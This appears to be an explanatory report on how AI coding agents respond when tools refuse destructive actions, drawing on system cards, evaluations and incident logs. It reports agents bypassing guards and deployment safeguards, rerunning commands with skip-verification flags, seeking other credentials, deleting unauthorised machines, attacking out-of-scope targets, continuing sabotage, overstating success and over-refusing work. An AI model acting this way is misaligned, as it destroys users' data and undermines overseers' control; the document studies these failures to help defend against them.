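Keeping deleted data costs money. If a job writes and deletes 100 GB of temporary files a day, a Google storage bucket that keeps deleted files for seven days soon holds about 700 GB of them, and Google charges for all of it. Google recommends putting such files in a separate bucket with soft deletion off. Instaclustr, which runs databases for other companies, turned soft deletion off in all the Google buckets it creates for its platform, because it considered the feature unnecessary there and customers were paying extra for it. In BigQuery, changing a single cell can cause the system to keep an old copy of a whole storage block, though only customers on one of the two billing plans pay separately for these copies.

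Because of these costs, an agent asked to cut the storage bill has an innocent reason to delete old versions, shorten retention periods and empty trash folders. A team that wants to keep these protections should say so in the task, and preferably deny the agent permission to change them.

Privacy law discourages long retention. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, and a company normally has a month to respond to a request. Seven days of soft deletion fit within that month, but a backup kept for 89 days doesn't. Restoring a backup can bring back data the company had already erased, so the company needs a separate list of erasures to reapply. Some companies encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and delete the key, which makes every copy unreadable at once. An agent with permission to delete keys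 could therefore make the backups useless, and the waiting period for key deletion would be the only protection.

### What a restored copy can't reverse

Restoring a database doesn't undo effects outside it, such as emails already sent. While PocketOS was running on its three-month-old backup, newer customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to sort out. Some services also don't restore all of their own settings. BigQuery's time travel doesn't bring back a table's metadata, and Google's soft deletion can't recover the access rules on certain folders.

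Recovering deleted data also doesn't make up for the time it was unavailable. AWS took 24 hours to restore Grigorev's database, and on the Saturday after the PocketOS deletion, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

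## What agents do when a tool refuses: measurements and incident logs

Accident reports show what an agent can do to a database or a home directory, but not how often it happens. The best available rates come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which test their new models and publish the results in documents called system cards. Both companies are measuring their own products, and most of their tests count destructive actions in general, not just overriding a guard.

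### Restarting sessions just before the damage

Anthropic's June 2026 card covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards. For the card, Anthropic collected sessions from its staff's own work in Claude Code in which a Claude model had done something destructive without adequate permission or against an explicit instruction. The actions included bypassing git hooks, deleting files and altering production databases.

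The researchers cut each transcript off just before the destructive action and had several models continue it for up to eight actions each. In preliminary trials, fewer than 2% of runs produced their first destructive command after the eighth action, so longer runs would have added little. In the simulated environment, a model that read a file usually got the original file, but another model, Claude Opus 4.7, made up the responses to all other commands. Opus 4.7 also scored each run from 0 to 10 on several scales, such as destructiveness, and saw only the commands, not the reasoning or comments.

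Mythos 5 was about as likely to do something destructive as Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, but its destructive actions tended to have larger effects, such as changing a shared database instead of local code. Mythos 5 acted destructively, bypassed guards, and went beyond the request more often than Opus 4.8 did. Anthropic calls this an apparent regression, and the differences are statistically significant. The results are average scores from a judge, so they don't show what share of guards Mythos 5 overrides.

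The same card describes destructive behaviour as rare because Anthropic flags only 1–2% of sessions. The rate among the experiment's restarted sessions is presumably much higher, because they all came from cases where a model had already done damage. The 1–2% figure also doesn't measure how often an agent overrides a guard after a refusal, since many sessions contain no refusal and a flagged session may involve a deletion that no guard would have blocked. Still, a team that runs 200 sessions a day would have two to four flagged sessions daily if its work resembled Anthropic's.

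Choosing sessions that went wrong can also distort the comparison between models. Suppose models A and B are equally careful overall, but A is careless with old branches and B with failing tests. If researchers restart only the sessions in which A went wrong, most will involve branches, and A will look much worse than B. Anthropic had seen this in earlier experiments, where Opus 4.6 was more destructive when it continued its own sessions. Anthropic therefore collected sessions from several Mythos and Opus versions, tested the models on each group and averaged the results. That should remove most of the bias, although a model that supplied no sessions would still have an advantage.

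Each model starts from a situation another model got into, and averaging doesn't change that. The test measures only the last step, so it misses precautions a more careful agent might have taken, such as making a backup or asking a question twenty steps earlier.

Another result in the card suggests that the inherited transcript affects what a model does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave models transcripts in which an agent had already begun to sabotage AI safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 1%. In the institute's tests without such a transcript, Mythos 5 never sabotaged research. Sabotage is very different from skipping a git hook, but if Mythos 5 is generally more inclined to continue what a transcript has started, that could explain part of its worse result in the restarted sessions.

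Two tests from April had shown an improvement. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview failed a "destructive production evaluation" 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview was also less destructive than Opus 4.6 when it continued restarted Claude Code sessions. The models became much more careful between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, but Mythos 5 then did worse than Opus 4.8, so a newer model isn't necessarily gentler with data.

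Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. That finding covers the model as a whole and gives little information about how it treats files and databases. Neither of Opus 5's known accidents, the deleted profile folder and the 22 dropped tables, involved a tool refusing, so they don't show how the model responds to a refusal.

### Runs that begin with a refusal

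Two tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) come closer to measuring what agents do when a tool refuses, because each run begins just after something has blocked the agent. They compare GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort.

The first test uses Auto-review, a guard in Codex. A second model reviews certain commands and can block them. The refusal includes an instruction to avoid similar actions. The agent passes if it stops or looks for a safer alternative. Sol failed in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying almost the same command. In 0.3% of runs, it tried to get past the guard by a method other than a documented override. Astra had no failures and made no such attempts.

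In the other test, an obstacle in the environment, such as an "access denied" error or a content policy, blocks the agent. OpenAI counts it as a failure if the agent tries to get the same result another way.

| What blocked the agent | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auto-review | Retrying a similar command or bypassing the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| A restriction in the environment | Seeking another way to the same result | 64% | 19% |

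The clear instruction in the refusal may well have helped reduce Sol's failures from 64% to 5%, but the tests also use different tasks and define failure differently. For example, an agent that looks for another way to finish the job can pass the first test but fail the second.

Sol's 5% is probably too low for a tool that prints its own override flag, because the Auto-review message warns the agent against trying again, whereas Prisma's old message included the flag for doing so. On the other hand, OpenAI ran both tests without its usual safeguards, and the second mostly covers low-stakes situations, where an agent can fail without destroying anything, for example by looking for another copy of a document after an access error.

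OpenAI wrote both tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have learned the right answers from them.

### Keeping the user's own edits

OpenAI's older measure involves a common accident in which a user edits a file while the agent is working on the same project, and the agent reverts the changes because it didn't make them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits. It also warns that simple requests such as "clean the folder" can lead to commands like `rm -rf` or a force push.

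OpenAI created a test of whether a model preserves such edits. In OwnYourAI's copy of the results, GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, the next three versions scored 0.70, 0.75 and 0.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88.

The card for the GPT-5.6 family adds a second score, for completing the task correctly without overwriting anything. This score is needed because a model that did nothing would also leave the user's work intact.

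| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Sol's slightly lower score may not mean that it is more careless, because OpenAI had tested earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious and trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them. The score of Luna, a smaller and cheaper model, dropped more. A team that switches its agents to a cheaper model may lose some protection for its files.

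These scores measure how careful a model is when nothing stops it. They may not predict whether it will respect a guard or add `--force` after a refusal.

### How often it happens in ordinary work

OpenAI has also estimated rates for everyday use. For the Astra card, it took 54,218 past Codex tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Sol and Astra each regenerate it with simulated tools. Unlike Anthropic's restarted sessions, these tasks weren't chosen because something had gone wrong.

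A monitoring model graded the results from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Sol received 73 level 3 flags, about one per 740 tasks, and Astra received 34, about one per 1,600. Neither received a level 4 flag, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

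These rates are far below Anthropic's 1–2%, but Anthropic measured destructive behaviour over whole sessions, while OpenAI measured only a single final turn and included other kinds of serious misbehaviour. The rates also depend heavily on the severity threshold. At levels 1 and 2, which cover milder faults such as overstating success, the monitor flagged 19.46% of Sol's tasks and 13.62% of Astra's.

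Astra may also have behaved better because it suspected a test. Its reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. After removing the tasks where either model mentioned one, OpenAI still found about 57% fewer level-3 flags for Astra than for Sol. A model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so the comparison doesn't fully settle the question.

OpenAI's models, like Anthropic's, haven't improved steadily. In OpenAI's earlier simulation, Sol took level-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size.

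In one of Astra's flagged cases, a user asked it to make emergency changes and deploy them from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed production deployments only from the main branch. Astra bypassed it without using a documented override, then attempted the deployment. The user had arguably asked for this, but a person who requests a deployment may have no authority to waive the company's rule. An agent that checks only whether the user wants the result won't notice when the user lacks that authority.

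### Anthropic's incident log and the 93% figure

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several cases adapted from the company's internal log of agents' misbehaviour. In the clearest override, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with a flag that skips verification.

In other cases the agent guessed what the user meant. When one user asked it to "clean up old branches", it issued a command to delete branches on the remote, although the user may have meant only the local ones. When another said "cancel my job", the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it without knowing whose it was. Another agent hit a login error and began looking for other credentials instead of asking for permission. The log also includes attempts to run migrations against a production database.

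These cases show that agents sometimes skip checks even when working for the company that makes them. Anthropic doesn't report how many cases there were or how many sessions they were drawn from, so we can't tell how often this happens.

User reports have a similar weakness. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) collects complaints about Sol from July 2026. Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, reported losing nearly every file on his Mac during a clean-up task. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database after Sol decided, without being asked, to run "destructive integration tests". All the reported deletions happened in a mode that gives the agent full access with no sandbox. This is a good argument for using the sandbox, but people don't usually post about commands that a sandbox blocked, so we can't tell from these reports how much it reduces the risk.

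Claude Code normally asks the user before running commands or changing files, and Anthropic found that users approve 93% of these requests. The company connects this with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. That is plausible, but a careful user could have the same approval rate as an inattentive one. If five of 100 requests were dangerous, a careful user might refuse those five and two others. An inattentive user might also refuse seven, but more or less at random, and so approve nearly all of the dangerous ones. The share of dangerous requests that users approve would be a better measure.

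### Four explanations for overrides

Anthropic's post separates overeager behaviour from honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands what the user wants but goes beyond what the user has allowed in order to do it. An agent making an honest mistake misjudges what its action will affect, for example by thinking that a shared database is only for tests. Both agents may run the same command, so counting overrides doesn't distinguish between them.

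The evidence is strongest that agents do this because they are trying to complete the task. OpenAI suspects that Sol took extra level-3 actions partly because it was more persistent at the highest reasoning efforts. It also noticed that the effects could be stronger when the standing instructions emphasised persistence, which would be surprising if the model simply didn't understand its commands. Sol's retries after an Auto-review refusal fit the same explanation, because the refusal message included an instruction not to try similar commands.

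Anthropic's analysis of activity inside Mythos 5 also indicates that when the model takes reckless or destructive actions, it is aware that they are transgressive. This somewhat supports Madden's remark that an agent wants a successful exit code, but it doesn't mean the agent has a hidden aim of its own. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic is "fairly confident" that the worst behaviour it saw in earlier versions of Mythos Preview came from trying to solve users' tasks by unwanted means.

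Other cases happened because the agent misread the scope of an action. In one case from OpenAI, a user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7, which the user hadn't authorised it to delete. It killed active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later reported that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped when the user objected.

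OpenAI describes a general habit of reading instructions too permissively, in which a model assumes an action is allowed unless somebody has explicitly and unambiguously ruled it out. The UK AI Security Institute tested something close to this with Astra. It gave the model difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and counted how often it attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

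A clearer rule removed nearly all of the behaviour. But in a subset of runs that were more likely to go out of bounds, Astra's reasoning considered scope every time. "Misreading" is therefore a rather generous description, because the model considered the limit and then decided that it didn't apply. Its reasoning also often included the possibility that the environment might be simulated, which may have made it less cautious than it would be with real systems.

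Habits learned from training data may explain how agents respond to refusals, but there is little direct evidence for this. In the tests that begin after a refusal, the agent could be following a trained habit or reacting to the refusal message. The same is true of the retry with a skip-verification flag in Anthropic's log.

There is better evidence that rewards in training affect destructive behaviour, though mostly by reducing it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex on tasks in which a simulated user made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. The model scored 0.88 for avoiding destructive behaviour, up from 0.76 for the previous version. Some of the improvement may have come from new instructions in the Codex program telling the model to ask the user about conflicting edits. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 without the extra cautious instructions, so training probably accounts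 for much of it.

The opposite claim, that rewarding finished tasks teaches models to override guards, would fit Sol's persistence but is harder to establish. To test it, a company could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, penalise only one for unauthorised overrides, and compare how they behave with tools that were not in their training. OpenAI has done part of this by penalising cheating and unauthorised actions in training. Astra does better than Sol, but OpenAI changed many other things between the two models.

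### Agents that stop or ask

In the same tests, agents usually respected refusals. Sol, the worse of the two models in OpenAI's comparison, made no attempt to get around Auto-review in 95% of runs, even at maximum reasoning effort. Astra respected the restriction in 81% of runs in the harder test.

Telling an agent when to ask for approval also works well, at least in office software. OpenAI tested models on tasks in simulated workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items to confuse them. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to get the user's approval before acting.

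| Model | Destructive actions without the policy | Destructive actions with the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy was less effective against other kinds of harm. Sol still made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of cases, down from 38.0%. In a separate test of whether models ask for confirmation when they should, Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions and 0.93 for the general category.

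Asking for permission helps only if the agent waits for an answer. In the UK institute's cybersecurity challenges, Astra tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning shows that it recognised the messages as automated. This is a serious weakness for overnight and other non-interactive jobs, where an automated message may be the only reply the agent gets. A harness can prevent this by stopping the job until a person answers.

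An agent can also stop too easily. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, on 100 programming tasks that each contained one step designed to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request or a missing command. Each task ran three times without extra guidance and three times with rules learned from earlier failures. One rule was to diagnose a failed command before making a single limited correction and trying again.

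The rules cut the share of abnormal runs from 69.0% to 26.7% and raised the share of tasks completed successfully from 21.7% to 35.0%. "Abnormal" covers much more than destruction, including changing unrelated files and weakening tests. Dai and Wang found the main drawback was over-refusal, where the agent declined legitimate work.

### Changing the guard and keeping the task

Dai and Wang kept the tools and permissions the same and changed only the agent's instructions. The UK institute's reworded rules and OpenAI's confirmation policy also changed instructions. All three show that instructions matter, but none shows whether an agent behaves differently when the tool changes, for example when a refusal leaves out the override flag.

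An experiment could measure how agents respond when a tool refuses by giving them the same request and varying only the tool. For example, the request could be to make a database match a file that no longer mentions the `phone` column. The tool should be invented, so that its manual can't have been in any model's training data.

| Version of the tool | What happens on the first attempt |
| --- | --- |
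| No guard | The tool drops the column and reports success |
| Bare refusal | The tool says that the change would delete data |
| Printed override | The same message, plus the exact flag |
| Repair | The same message, plus a command that keeps the data in a renamed column |
| Named target | The same message, plus the database's address and the number of rows |
| Server-side guard | The bare refusal, but no flag gets past it |

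Half of the runs should use a disposable test database, where dropping the column is fine, and the other half should use a copy of a production database full of customer records. The agent should be able to tell which one it has by inspecting it. Without the test databases, a tool that made agents give up on everything would appear to be the best design. Wu and colleagues addressed the same problem in their trial of Caper by pairing each dangerous task with a matching harmless one.

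The researchers should record whether the phone numbers were preserved and whether the agent finished the job. They should also record whether it checked the database before using an override, asked the user, or reached the same result some other way. Each run should start at the beginning of the task, so that an agent gets credit for making a backup before its first attempt. Some runs should include a simulated user who answers questions, and others should have nobody available.

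The experiment could also test for habits from training data, by counting how often an agent adds `--force` on its first attempt.

Reliably distinguishing a tool that agents override 10% of the time from one they override 20% of the time takes about 200 independent runs of each version. Distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 runs of each. The runs should cover many different tasks, since 200 repetitions of the phone-number task would mostly measure how agents treat phone numbers.
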